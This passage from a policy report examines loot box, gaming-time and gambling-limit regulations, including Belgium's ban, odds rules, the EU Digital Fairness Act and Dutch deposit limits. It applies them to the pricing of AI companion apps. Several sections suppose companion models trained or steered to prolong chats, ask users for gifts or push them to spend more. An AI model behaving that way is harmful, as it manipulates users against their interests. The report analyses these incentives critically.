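| Japan | No "complete gacha" (2012) | In force; ordinary gacha is legal |
| Brazil | No loot boxes in games for minors (2025) | In force since March 2026 |
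| China | Companies must publish the odds (2017) | Still required |
| South Korea | Companies must publish the odds (2024) | In force |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary industry principles (2023) | New four-point plan agreed |
| Australia | Higher minimum age ratings (2024) | In force |
| United States | Settlement over Genshin Impact (2025) | Binds one company |
| European Union | Principles on in-game currencies (2025) | Guidance; binding rules proposed |

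### Belgium's ban

Loot boxes became a political issue in late 2017, when players protested against the ones in Star Wars Battlefront II, a game by the American publisher Electronic Arts (EA). EA removed the paid boxes shortly before the official launch, although no regulator had ordered it to.

The Belgian Gaming Commission, which oversees casinos and betting, decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law. *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games* explains that Belgium's definition of gambling covers every in-game purchase with a random element. Most other countries' definitions exclude most loot boxes because players can rarely win real money. Companies that kept selling loot boxes in Belgium risked prosecution and, according to Meschik and colleagues, fines of up to €800,000.

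MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* reports that Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix complied with the ban by ending loot box sales in Belgium, and that Activision Blizzard did not release one of its games there. EA still let Belgian FIFA players earn packs of random footballers through play, and said that ending paid sales would not materially affect its finances.

Many other companies ignored the ban. For *Breaking Ban* (Xiao, 2023), Leon Xiao, a researcher in video game law, checked whether the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022 sold loot boxes for real money. He stopped at the payment page because completing a purchase might have been illegal. He found that 82 of the games still sold loot boxes. The share was almost the same in Britain, which has no ban. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*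 (Xiao and Lund, 2025) found loot boxes in 83 of the top 100 iPhone games there in January 2024 and 81 that July.

The Belgian figure does not measure what share of companies obeyed the ban. A chart of the highest-grossing games leaves out any game that its publisher withdrew, and a game that stopped selling loot boxes may have earned too little to stay on the chart. Games that broke the law could then take their places. A weakly enforced ban can therefore move revenue from companies that obey it to companies that don't, without reducing what players spend. Xiao's study counted games and did not measure spending, so the ban's effect on total spending is unknown.

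Xiao and Lund attribute the failure mainly to a lack of resources. The Belgian regulator had the money and staff to watch a traditional gambling industry, but mobile games come from many smaller companies, often based abroad. Such a company might risk ignoring the ban. If its game earns R a year from Belgian loot boxes and it faces a yearly probability q of a fine F, its expected gain is R − qF. For example, if R is €200,000 and F is €800,000, ignoring the ban is profitable if the yearly chance of a fine is below one in four. The threat of criminal prosecution would make some companies more cautious than this calculation suggests.

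The ban is still law. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, a record of how Xiao's research has influenced policy, notes that a court in Antwerp confirmed in January 2025 that paid loot boxes are illegal. The case was against Apple, whose App Store carries the games. The court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, but the parties settled before it could answer. By then the gaming commission had admitted that the ban "proved difficult to enforce" and concluded that a ban was not desirable. Holding app stores responsible would help a short-staffed regulator, which could deal with two large companies instead of hundreds of small ones.

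### Partial bans in the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil

The Dutch gambling authority also thought that loot boxes in several popular games, including FIFA, probably broke gambling law, according to *Don't Gamble With Children's Rights*. In 2019 it ordered EA to change its FIFA packs or pay penalties of up to €10 million. EA challenged the order, and in March 2022 the country's highest administrative court overturned it. The court held that the packs were not a separate game of chance, because players mostly obtained and used them as part of a larger game of skill. EA could therefore keep selling the packs in the Netherlands, although it had withdrawn them from sale in Belgium.

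*Don't Gamble With Children's Rights* explains that Dutch consumer law still requires an offer to sell a loot box to state its price in euros and the chance of getting a rare item. The Netherlands is also planning a ban, according to Meschik and colleagues.

Japan banned one design and left the rest alone. In a "complete gacha", players paid for random cards and received a special prize once they had collected a whole set. Suppose a set has ten equally likely cards. The first draw always produces a new card, but a player with nine of the ten needs another ten draws on average to find the last. The average for the whole set is

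10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 draws,

and the last three cards account for about 18 of them. At 300 yen a draw, the set costs nearly 8,800 yen on average. Players pay most when they are closest to finishing, and giving up then seems most wasteful.

Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency announced in May 2012 that this design broke an existing rule on prizes. The largest mobile game platforms agreed to drop it within weeks. Shares in two of them, GREE and DeNA, had fallen by at least a fifth in a day on the first reports, so investors evidently expected the rule to cost the companies money. But a company could replace the set with a single prize that players win, on average, once in every 29 draws, and players who kept drawing until they won it would pay the same amount on average. Companies complied with the rule and redesigned their loot boxes, but they kept selling random prizes. The puzzle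 game that Amano and Simonov studied came out three years after the ban and earned 96% of its in-game revenue from ordinary loot boxes.

Brazil's law on children's online safety, which took effect in March 2026, bans loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them. If enforced, the ban removes income from a whole group of players, which Japan's rule did not. Companies can either remove loot boxes or restrict a game to adults. A company that earns most of its revenue from adults may prefer to restrict the game, especially if removing loot boxes would mean maintaining a separate Brazilian version.

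### What took the place of loot boxes

Some redesigns have changed little beyond the feature that caused the legal trouble. In France in 2019, Valve gave Counter-Strike players a scanner that showed what was in a box before they paid to open it. A player who scanned a box had to buy its contents before scanning another. Players therefore knew what they were buying, but they still paid for the chance to see what came next. Such a design can fall outside a definition of gambling based on the purchase and still keep much of the temptation.

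Psyonix went further with its car football game, Rocket League, replacing random crates worldwide at the end of 2019 with "blueprints", which show the item and its price. Belgium's rule may have contributed to that decision, but a rule in one small country cannot explain a worldwide change by itself. Blizzard likewise dropped paid loot boxes when it launched Overwatch 2 in 2022, and sold battle passes and individual items instead. Regulation was only one possible reason, since players had disliked loot boxes for years and rival games were already making money from battle passes.

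Switching from loot boxes to battle passes changes what is profitable more than any change to the boxes themselves. At the $3.40 per box that players paid in the Japanese puzzle game, someone who buys 50 boxes in a season spends $170. A company that sells only a $10 pass needs 17 buyers to earn the same amount. Companies that sell passes therefore have less reason to design their games around a few heavy spenders, unless they also sell ways to skip ahead in the pass, as some do.

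A battle pass gives a company a stronger reason than loot boxes do to keep people playing. Buyers who stop halfway through the season lose rewards they feel they have already paid for, and the company needs them to keep playing if it wants them to buy the next pass. A companion operator that replaced credits with a monthly pass and daily rewards would have less reason to prolong a conversation and more reason to make a missed day feel like a loss. A regulator that restricts one way of charging also has to consider what companies will replace it with.

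Removing loot boxes may reduce spending among the people most at risk, as it seems to have done among problem gamblers who played Heroes of the Storm. But those players may have spent more in other games.

### Publishing the odds

Companies have less reason to resist a rule that requires them to publish odds, because they can keep selling the same boxes at the same prices. Suppose a rare character appears in 1% of boxes and each box costs $3. A player who keeps buying until the character appears will spend $300 on average, but 37% of players will still not have it after 100 boxes (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Publishing the odds lets players work this out, but many will not, and some will expect a prize after a long run of bad luck.

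China has required companies to publish loot box odds since 2017. An earlier study by Xiao and colleagues found published odds for about 96% of the high-grossing iPhone games that sold loot boxes there, but only 5.5% displayed them in the most prominent way. Xiao and Lund also note that companies mostly chose formats that players could easily miss. The Chinese rules at first also restricted the direct sale of random draws. Blizzard responded by selling Overwatch players a small amount of in-game currency and adding the loot boxes as a "gift", so players still paid money and received random prizes.

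Xiao, Fraser and Newall published a survey of Chinese players in 2022 in which 84.6% of loot box buyers had seen published odds. Of those, 19.3% said they had spent less as a result, or about one in six of all buyers. People may misremember what changed their spending, and the survey does not show how much money they saved. Still, the results suggest that published odds have a modest effect on some buyers and none on most.

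South Korea introduced its own law in March 2024. *Better than industry self-regulation* examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there during the first weeks and found higher compliance than voluntary rules had produced elsewhere. The law exempts companies with average annual revenue below about $72,000, but nearly all high-grossing games earn well above that. Active enforcement probably explains much of the difference from Britain, where a voluntary rule on odds achieved very little.

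Korean companies also had a recent warning about false odds. In January 2024 the country's Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon 11.6 billion won, about $9 million, over its online game MapleStory. Nexon sold "Cubes", which randomly changed the bonuses on a player's equipment. It had secretly lowered the chances of some popular bonuses and made some of the best combinations impossible to get. The commission imposed the fine under existing consumer law because the new odds law had not yet taken effect.

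Nexon then stopped selling Cubes for money in the Korean version of the game and later agreed to compensate hundreds of thousands of players. Publishing odds makes secret changes riskier, because players can record their results and compare them with the published figures, but it does not by itself make a box less profitable. A companion operator has no odds to publish when it sells ordinary messages. The nearest equivalent would be to disclose which measures it used to train its model, which users would find much harder to check.

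### Britain's voluntary rules

The British government decided in 2022 to let the games industry try to regulate itself before considering a law. DCMS, the department responsible for the industry, called for "tangible industry-led solutions" in its *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes*. A year later the trade body Ukie published 11 principles. They include more lenient refunds when a child buys something without a parent's knowledge and, according to CMS's *Loot boxes*, a commitment to act against the illegal resale of prizes. Companies had until 18 July 2024 to comply.

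Xiao and Lund tested three of the principles on the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games, once before and once after the deadline. They played each game for an hour, looking for loot boxes, and said they were 17 whenever a game asked their age. Before collecting any data, they published their rule that compliance below 80% would count as inadequate. The table shows the share of games with loot boxes that met each requirement.

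| Requirement | From January 2024 | From July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent before a minor can buy | 0–9.8% | 0–12.5% |
| Loot boxes disclosed on the App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Odds published for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| Odds published for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |

The ranges for parental consent reflect a disagreement about what counts. No game asked a parent to approve a loot box, but a few refused to let 17-year-olds play at all. Most of those refusals were easy to get round. In Coin Master, for example, the player only had to press a button marked "confirm". The fall in the share with complete odds is less certain than the other results, because the researchers probably missed some loot boxes the first time.

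Even games that did disclose made their notices inconspicuous. Every notice on the App Store appeared only after the user tapped "more". After the deadline, only 12.3% of games with loot boxes published odds in a way the researchers considered reasonably prominent.

Xiao sent the government and Ukie lists of the games that had broken the rules on notices and odds, with screenshots. All 81 stayed on the App Store after the deadline. Of the 72 that had lacked a notice and still sold loot boxes, 11 added one. None of the 70 with missing odds added them. Some of the new notices probably resulted from complaints Xiao had made to regulators in other countries. Only two games complied with both rules before the deadline, and the advertising regulator had forced one of them, F1 Clash, to do so after Xiao complained. He is therefore a campaigner as well as a researcher, but the published evidence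 and the thresholds set in advance make the results easier to trust.

The low rate of notices shows that a rule can fail even when it is easy to follow. Xiao and Lund point out that adding a notice takes a few minutes. Companies may have feared that notices would put off customers, or they may have seen no reason to add them when nobody punished companies that didn't.

Ukie objected to the test of parental consent because it ignored controls built into the phone, such as Apple's "Ask to Buy", which lets a parent approve every purchase. Xiao and Lund reply that most games sell loot boxes for a virtual currency, so the parent gets a request to buy "Green Gems" but none when the child spends them on a loot box. Credits in a companion app create the same problem, because a parent could approve $10 of credits without knowing whether the child would spend them on a picture or on several hours of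 conversation.

The UK government has now accepted that the voluntary system is not working well enough. DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) cites new research in which 45% of children had spent money on loot boxes. Parental controls were widely available and most parents knew about them, but a third of parents lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes. PUBLIC, which ran the research, surveyed 2,331 adults and 2,493 students and studied 20 people in more depth.

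Ukie has agreed to a four-point plan covering age checks, awareness of risks, clearer information and monitoring. It cites parental controls, spending limits and new age ratings as signs of progress. Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Loot Box Plan* that a detailed plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider a law if progress is too slow. The government made much the same threat in 2022. Effective age checks could reduce what companies earn from children, while the plan's other parts mainly affect what parents know and what companies report.

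### Age ratings

Since September 2024, Australia has rated newly classified games with paid loot boxes at least M ("not recommended for children under 15"). The rating is advisory, so shops can still sell these games to younger children. Games that simulate gambling, such as virtual casinos, must be restricted to adults. That restriction can reduce a game's sales, but an M rating does so only if parents or stores act on it.

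In June 2026 PEGI, the rating system used across most of Europe, began giving games that sell paid random items a rating of at least 16. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) reports that EA's football series moved up from PEGI 3 as a result. EA could presumably have kept a lower rating by removing paid packs, so its decision to keep them suggests that they are worth more to it than a rating suitable for young children. A rating can also reduce sales without changing a game's design, but no figures yet show whether this one has.

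### Currencies and credits

The rules most relevant to companion apps concern virtual money. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a $20 million settlement with the company behind Genshin Impact, a game where players buy one currency, exchange it for another and use that to draw characters. The commission alleged that this system hid how much players were spending and misled them about their chances of winning. The settlement requires the company to disclose odds and exchange rates, offer loot boxes for real money as well as virtual currency, and get a parent's consent before selling them to children under 16. The consent rule can reduce sales directly, while the currency rules affect what players know, which may or may not change what they buy.

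Two months later the EU's network of national consumer authorities published seven principles on in-game currencies, alongside a case against the Swedish company behind Star Stable Online, a horse game popular with children. Servant Volquin (2026), in *Video games. Will the European Commission ban virtual currencies?*, identifies the authorities' main targets as bundles, unclear prices, withdrawal rights and the protection of minors. In practice, the principles ask companies to:

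- show the price of each item in real money as well as in virtual currency;
- avoid chains of currencies that make the real price hard to work out;
- let customers buy the amount of currency they need, instead of forcing them to buy a larger bundle;
- give clear information before a purchase;
- respect the 14-day right to cancel, including for unused currency;
- use fair contract terms;
- take account of children and other vulnerable customers.

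The principles are guidance on how existing consumer law applies to games. That law also applies to other traders, and companion apps use many of the same practices, including bundles that leave users with "loose change".

If a companion app that sells 1,000 credits for €10 followed the principles, it would show that a five-credit reply costs five cents. Displaying this price may matter more than displaying loot box odds does. Credits weaken the "taxi meter" feeling that leads people to ration their use, and a price in euros beside every reply could bring it back. The operator might then sell fewer messages, even with the same price and margin per message.

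The rule on bundles affects income more directly, because the operator keeps the money for credits that users never spend, which is €2 if someone leaves with 200 of them. Smaller bundles and refunds would take away some of this money and make the operator's income depend more on the messages users send. To earn the same €2, the operator would have to keep the user talking for 40 more replies. A rule that makes credits fairer could therefore slightly strengthen the incentive to train a model for longer conversations.

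The European Commission proposed binding rules in the Digital Fairness Act in November 2026. The Act would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty specific obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s, let every player switch them off, and allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

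The proposal would make some of the 2025 principles on currencies binding. Petrov explains that companies would have to ignore bulk discounts when they convert a price into real money, as the principles already ask. If the companion app also sold 3,000 credits for €24, a reply would cost four cents at that rate, but the app would have to display the undiscounted price of five cents. Games aimed at minors would have to keep paid currency switched off until a parent approved it. It is unclear whether that would also stop a child from spending currency they already had.

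Petrov also points out a conflict with the new age ratings. The draft lets regulators use a game's rating as evidence of whether it is aimed at minors, and the industry takes this to mean that the ban covers every game rated below PEGI 18. A game with paid loot boxes now gets at least PEGI 16, so it could still fall under the ban. A publisher that wanted to keep selling them would need an adults-only rating, and even then could not sell them to players it knew were under 18. As in Brazil, companies could respond by raising a game's age rating instead of changing the game.

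The industry has resisted this proposal much more strongly than it did Britain's voluntary principles. Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) reports that two European trade bodies used those words to describe it and said it would weaken existing protections. The president of King, which makes Candy Crush, warned of "dramatic consequences" for more than 1,000 European mobile studios, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026). Companies have an interest in exaggerating what a rule will cost them, but a ban backed by fines of 6% of turnover is harder to ignore than the British rules on notices and odds, which the industry helped to write and most games then ignored.

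## Limits on time, stakes and losses in games and gambling

Loot box rules mostly govern what a company sells and how it describes the sale. Other rules limit how long people can play, how much they can stake on a bet or how much they can lose in a month. These limits are closer to per-message pricing because they restrict the number of units an operator can sell, the price of each unit or the total bill. Some also apply in markets where a few customers supply much of the revenue. The Dutch gambling regulator's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (Kansspelautoriteit, 2026) shows that accounts losing more than €1,000 a month supplied 74% of online gambling revenue before the Netherlands restricted deposits in October 2024.

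### China's limits on children's playing time

From November 2019, China allowed under-18s to play online games for 1.5 hours on a weekday and three hours on a weekend day or public holiday, but never between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. It also capped monthly spending at 200 yuan for children aged 8 to 15 and 400 yuan for those aged 16 and 17. In September 2021 it restricted play to between 8 and 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Xiao (2021) calculates in *People's Republic of China Legal Update* that this cut the total for a normal week from 13.5 hours to three.

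The largest study of these rules found no sign that they worked. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed 7.04 billion hours of play in China during the 11 weeks before and after the 2019 rule took effect. They counted a player profile as heavy in any week with more than four hours of play a day on six days. On average, 0.77% of profiles were heavy before the rule and 0.88% after it. The researchers had decided in advance that only a doubling or halving of the odds of heavy play would matter in practice. Several countries without such a rule saw larger increases over the same weeks. Heavy play also rose slightly after the 2021 rule, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

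The data did not include players' ages, which makes the result weaker than it looks. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time in its Chinese games in September 2020. If the same share of heavy profiles in the study had belonged to minors, and all of them had stopped playing heavily, the total would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, which is less than it ordinarily changed from week to week. The records also came from games built with Unity, a toolkit popular with small developers, who may find it harder than Tencent to check ages. Zendle and colleagues still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation, but they acknowledge that children could have played less while adults played more.

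Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time fell sharply, to 0.7% in September 2021, and that their share of receipts fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. These figures probably overstate the effect, because a child who plays on a parent's account counts as an adult. Xiao points out that children could also buy verified adult accounts online. Some companies used facial recognition to catch children using adult accounts, but the 2021 rule did not explicitly require it.

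Minors spent 88% less time in Tencent's games in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, but the company's revenue from them fell by only 73%, according to Game World Observer. Each remaining hour therefore brought in more than twice as much revenue (0.27 ÷ 0.12 = 2.25). Perhaps the children who kept playing were the keenest spenders, or children kept buying things for their characters. Either way, a limit on time does not reduce revenue proportionally when a company can sell something other than time.

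Xiao expected the rule to change how companies design games for children. Children who may play on only three days a week cannot collect a login bonus every day, and those without time to finish a battle pass have little reason to buy one. He also thought some companies would do better to give up on young players. Under-16s accounted for 2.6% of Tencent's game revenue in China in the second quarter of 2021, an amount that might not cover the cost of checking everyone's age.

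In December 2023, the same Chinese regulator published draft rules that would have affected adults too. They would have banned rewards for daily logins, first purchases and consecutive purchases, and required every game to limit how much users could top up. Shares in Tencent fell by about 12% that day, and shares in its rival NetEase fell by about a quarter. The regulator removed the draft from its website the following month. Investors evidently thought these rules would cost the companies much more than the loss of children's spending, but it is unclear from the share prices whether the spending limits or the ban on rewards worried them more.

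### Lower stakes in Britain

In April 2019, Britain cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, electronic gambling machines found mainly in betting shops, from £100 to £2 a spin. At one spin every 20 seconds, the most a player could stake in an hour fell from £18,000 to £360, too large a drop to make up by playing for longer.

Players lost £624 million on the terminals between October 2018 and September 2019, compared with more than £1.1 billion in the twelve months before the cut, according to The Christian Institute's *Money lost to addictive FOBTs drops dramatically*, a campaign group's summary of official data. GGB News' *U.K. Betting Shops Hit By Stakes Reduction* gives the fall as 46.4%. That understates the effect, because both periods include the last six months before the cut. The whole fall of about £540 million must therefore have come from the other six months of each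 period. If players had lost money at a steady rate before the cut, they lost only about £40 million in the six months after it.

Some of the money moved to other machines. Revenue from the B3 category, whose maximum stake was already £2, rose by 18.5%, or roughly £200 million, to £1.3 billion. If the two percentages cover the same periods, B3 machines recovered nearly two fifths of what the terminals lost. Zarb-Cousin (2020), who campaigned for the cut, adds that bookmakers were moving shop customers to online gambling, which costs less to run. He counts 8,320 betting shops before the cut and 7,681 in March 2020. GGB News reports a steeper fall of 12.1% by October 2019, which would still be only about 1,000 shops. In *Bookies’ warnings to government exposed as false*, Zarb-Cousin recalls that the industry had warned that 4,500 were at risk.

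Britain extended stake limits to online slot games in 2025, with a maximum of £5 a spin from April and £2 for people under 25 from May. Revenue continued to grow, reaching £773 million in January to March 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). Amusement Network's *UK Gambling Market Sees Online Growth Amidst Decline in High Street Betting* reports growth of 11% in the year before the limits. The number of active accounts rose by only 6% in the year to March 2026, so the average account lost about 6% more. Losses per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, but some operators had changed how they measured sessions.

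The online limit was much milder than the one on betting terminals. Players lost an average of three pence a spin, so a £5 stake was already far above normal. The total could also hide a fall among people who used to stake £50 a spin, because the published figures do not separate them from everyone else.

A stake limit reduces what an operator earns from each bet, but the operator still profits from extra bets. The equivalent for a companion app would be a maximum price per message. If each reply costs 0.5 cents to produce, lowering the price from 2 cents to 1 cent cuts the operator's profit on each extra message from 1.5 cents to 0.5 cents. The incentive to train for long conversations would shrink by two thirds, but it would disappear only if the price fell to the cost of a reply.

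### Norway's removal of slot machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, many in supermarkets, shopping centres and bus stations. The government stopped them from accepting banknotes in July 2006 and removed them all a year later. From 2009 the state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, installed about a fifth as many new machines, which required a personal card and enforced a loss limit.

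Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, combined surveys of about 28,000 people to see what Norwegians did instead. The table shows the estimated share who had taken part in each kind of gambling in the previous year.

| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
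| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino games, bingo and scratch cards | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Most former slot players did not move to the nearest substitutes. Participation in slots fell by 17 percentage points after the ban, while participation in bingo halls and on foreign websites rose by only 0.6 points each. The later rise in online games came mainly after Norsk Tipping launched its own in 2014. The surveys recorded whether people gambled but not how much they lost, so a few heavy players could have moved a lot of spending abroad without changing these percentages much. Response rates were also low, at about 10% in 2010 and 4% in an identical survey in 2020.

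Harm seems to have fallen as well. Engebø and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 1,293 former slot players before and after the ban and found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterwards. In another study they cite, half of the frequent slot players cut down or stopped. Science Norway reports that slot players fell from a majority of people seeking treatment for gambling to a third, though this doesn't show whether the number of patients changed.

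Companion users may find it easier to switch to a substitute than Norwegian slot players did in 2007. When the slot machines were removed from supermarkets, players had to find another kind of gambling, while a companion user can install one of several hundred similar apps in a minute. Attachment to a particular character would slow some users down.

### Compulsory limits on losses

In 2016 Norsk Tipping introduced a compulsory limit on each customer's total losses across all its games, which Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit* describes as the first in the world. The limit is 20,000 kroner a month for most adults, with lower ones for riskier games. After noticing that revenue from high-risk players was rising, the company cut its monthly limit for online casino and similar games from 10,000 kroner to 7,500 and then 5,000 (€485). The company forecast that the last cut would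 reduce players' losses by 150 to 175 million kroner a year, according to Focus Gaming News' *Norsk Tipping cuts monthly loss limits again*. That is less than 2% of the 10.2 billion kroner in net gambling revenue the company reported for 2024.

The number of Norwegians with gambling problems fell from about 55,000 in 2019 to 23,000 in a survey published in 2023, according to Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says* (2023). Loss limits explain only part of the fall. Norway had also restricted advertising and blocked payments to foreign gambling sites, as Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health notes in *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*. Norsk Tipping is also state-owned, pays no performance bonuses and runs no VIP schemes, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how a business that needs the money would respond to loss limits.

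The Dutch rules of October 2024 apply to private companies. Once an adult aged 24 or over has deposited €700 more than they have withdrawn in a calendar month, the operator should block further deposits unless it establishes that the customer can afford them. The threshold for younger adults is €300. The Kansspelautoriteit, the Dutch gambling regulator, compared accounts before and after the rules took effect.

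| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts above the deposit threshold | 9.7% | 2.2% (March 2025) |
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
| Accounts losing more than €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Their share of revenue | 74% | 21% |

Total revenue in May 2025 was 16% lower than in September 2024. A rise in gambling tax in January 2025 may have contributed, but the change in who supplied the revenue happened as soon as the rules took effect, so the tax cannot explain it. The limit on money also reduced how often some people played, as fewer accounts gambled on 16 or more days a month.

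Part of the drop from 74% to 21% comes from heavy losers moving just below the €1,000 line. Averaged over all accounts, monthly losses from those above the line fell from roughly €86 to €17 after the rules, while losses from the rest rose from about €30 to €64. Many of the accounts below the line must belong to former heavy losers who now stop near €700. The threshold also applies separately at each operator, and Dutch players have 2.4 accounts on average, so some people may still lose well over €1,000 in total.

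Even so, the rules changed what is profitable for an operator. In the earlier example, a change makes heavy spenders pay 20% more and everyone else 10% less. With the old revenue shares, it would raise the operator's revenue by 12% (0.74 × 20% − 0.26 × 10%). With the new ones, it would reduce revenue by 4% (0.21 × 20% − 0.79 × 10%). The deposit threshold would probably prevent much of the increase among heavy losers anyway.

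Some of the missing money may have gone to illegal sites. Dutch Google searches for the 100 largest illegal sites rose by 23% after the rules took effect. The share of players who used only legal sites stayed at about 93%, but 4% of accounts used to supply three quarters of the revenue, and those customers could have left without changing that share much. According to SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* (2026), Norway's regulator has a similar worry about people who reach Norsk Tipping's limits, and estimates that foreign operators hold 12% to 14% of the country's gambling market.

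Paf, a gambling company owned by the government of Finland's Åland Islands, voluntarily limited each customer's losses to €30,000 a year in 2018 and had lowered the limit to €15,000 by February 2026. Customers who lost between those two amounts brought in €18.3 million in 2024, about a tenth of Paf's revenue, according to Focus Gaming News' *Paf wants to reduce its annual player loss limits even further*. Yet Paf had record revenue of €214.5 million in 2025, when the limit was €16,000. SBC News' *Paf passes €200m revenue mark in 2025* (2026) reports that revenue from customers losing less than €8,000 a year rose by 17.5%.

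Paf's results show that a gambling company can grow while capping its biggest customers' spending, but not that the cap caused the growth. Its chief executive, Christer Fahlstedt, has said that customers who reach the limit can easily carry on with another operator, so he wants national limits. A company that caps spending when its rivals do not gives up revenue that they can pick up.

### Chosen limits and warnings

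Companies usually prefer to let customers set their own limits, and many people choose sensible ones. Norsk Tipping makes customers set a personal limit for its riskier games, and the average, according to SBC News (2025), is 3,600 kroner a month, far below the compulsory maximum. But people who struggle to control their gambling may choose a high limit or raise it later. Dutch law has required online gamblers to set limits since 2021. *Behavioural insights in setting playing limits*, a Dutch study of ways to encourage lower limits, notes that gamblers often set them too high to prevent problem gambling.

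Small obstacles affect what people choose. Before October 2024, the vast majority of new Dutch players set a monthly deposit limit above €350, or €150 for young adults. Since then, anyone who wants a limit above these amounts has first had to speak to the operator about the risks, and fewer than half of new players have one.

Setting limits does not always reduce losses. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring prompted some of more than 4,000 new online gambling customers in Finland to set a deposit limit of any size. Prompted customers were much more likely to set a limit than those who received no prompt, but they did not lose less. Self-chosen limits worked better in Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment, perhaps because most participants could not override them on the spot.

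Warnings can work when they are personal. In another randomised trial from 2019, Jonsson and colleagues told customers among the top 0.5% of spenders at Norsk Tipping how much they had lost. Over the next twelve weeks, expected losses (the amount staked multiplied by the house's average edge) fell by 29% in the group assigned to a phone call and 15% in the group assigned to a letter, compared with 3% in a group that was not contacted. Norsk Tipping still makes such calls, but they reached only 4,308 of its 2.3 million customers in 2024.

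Automated warnings are cheaper, and a company can send them without doing much to stop anyone. In one Gambling Commission case, a customer of the British betting company Betfair staked £86,000 and lost £6,000 in 16 days. The customer received four automated messages, but no staff reviewed the account. An operator that earns more when people ignore a warning has little reason to test which wording works best. A companion operator could have the character deliver the warning, which might make it more persuasive or give the user another reason to keep chatting.

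### A monthly cap on spending for messages

A compulsory spending cap would change the incentives behind per-message pricing more than a warning or a lower price. If B is the most a user may spend in a month, and p, c and m are again the price, cost and number of messages, the operator's margin is

(p − c)m while pm is below B, and B − cm once the user has reached the cap, if the chat continues.

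The second expression is the margin on a flat subscription with a fee of B. British chat lines are in the same position once a call hits its price cap. If an operator charges 2 cents a message and spends half a cent on each, a user with a $12 cap reaches it after 600 messages. If that user sends 1,200, the operator keeps $6 after costs. A new model that raises the total to 1,320 messages would earn the operator another $1.80 without the cap, but with the cap it reduces the margin by 60 cents.

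The operator could instead stop the chat at the cap. It would then keep $9 on the first 600 messages and gain nothing from a model that makes the user want more. It would still have a reason to keep the user attached until the cap resets the next month. It would also still earn 1.5 cents on every extra message from users below the cap, so it might try harder to get them to talk longer.

The effect of a spending cap depends on how high it is and what it covers. Paying users of Talkie and Xingye spend about 60 cents a month on average, so a $12 cap would affect only the few who spend far more. If the cap covered messages but not gifts or pictures, the character could start asking for gifts. If it applied to each app separately, someone using three apps could spend $36. If users could buy credits before the cap began and spend them later, the cap would not limit those purchases.

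### Limits on messages and time

A limit on messages or time works differently because it restricts use whether or not the user pays. The table compares limits for a user who would otherwise send 1,200 messages a month. It uses the same illustrative prices and costs as before: 2 cents a message, a $10 subscription, or 0.7 cents of advertising revenue per message.

| Operator's monthly margin | Metered | Subscription | Advertising |
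|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $18.00 | $4.00 | $2.40 |
| $12 spending cap, chat continues | $6.00 | $4.00 | $2.40 |
| $12 spending cap, chat stops | $9.00 | $4.00 | $2.40 |
| Limit of 600 messages | $9.00 | $7.00 | $1.20 |

The message limit halves the margin of the metered operator and the advertising operator but raises the subscription operator's by 75%, because the subscriber pays the same fee for half as many replies. Some subscribers would cancel. Before the limit, 10% left each month and the operator earned $40 over an average subscription. With the new monthly margin of $7, it would earn more than that unless the share leaving each month rose to 17.5%. A subscription operator might therefore support the limit, while a metered operator would oppose it. But the limit would not weaken the subscription operator's main reason to make the model hard to leave, which is to stop people cancelling.

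An operator that charges per message can still earn more when a user's chat time is limited. Suppose a user may chat for an hour a day and sends two messages a minute at 2 cents each. The operator earns $2.40. If a new model gets the user to send three shorter messages a minute, the operator earns $3.60 in the same hour. It could also raise its price, or sell pictures and gifts during the hour. A time limit could therefore lead to a companion that pushes the user harder to spend money, even as they spend less time together.

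## Rules for companion apps and what they do to revenue

None of the main laws on companion apps caps what an adult can spend or limits the price of a message. Most of them followed reports of suicide and self-harm among young users, and their strictest provisions protect only people under 18. The laws can still affect an operator's revenue, because an age check may turn paying users away and a ban on affectionate talk may make a character less absorbing.

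| Law | In force from | Whom it protects | Maximum penalty |
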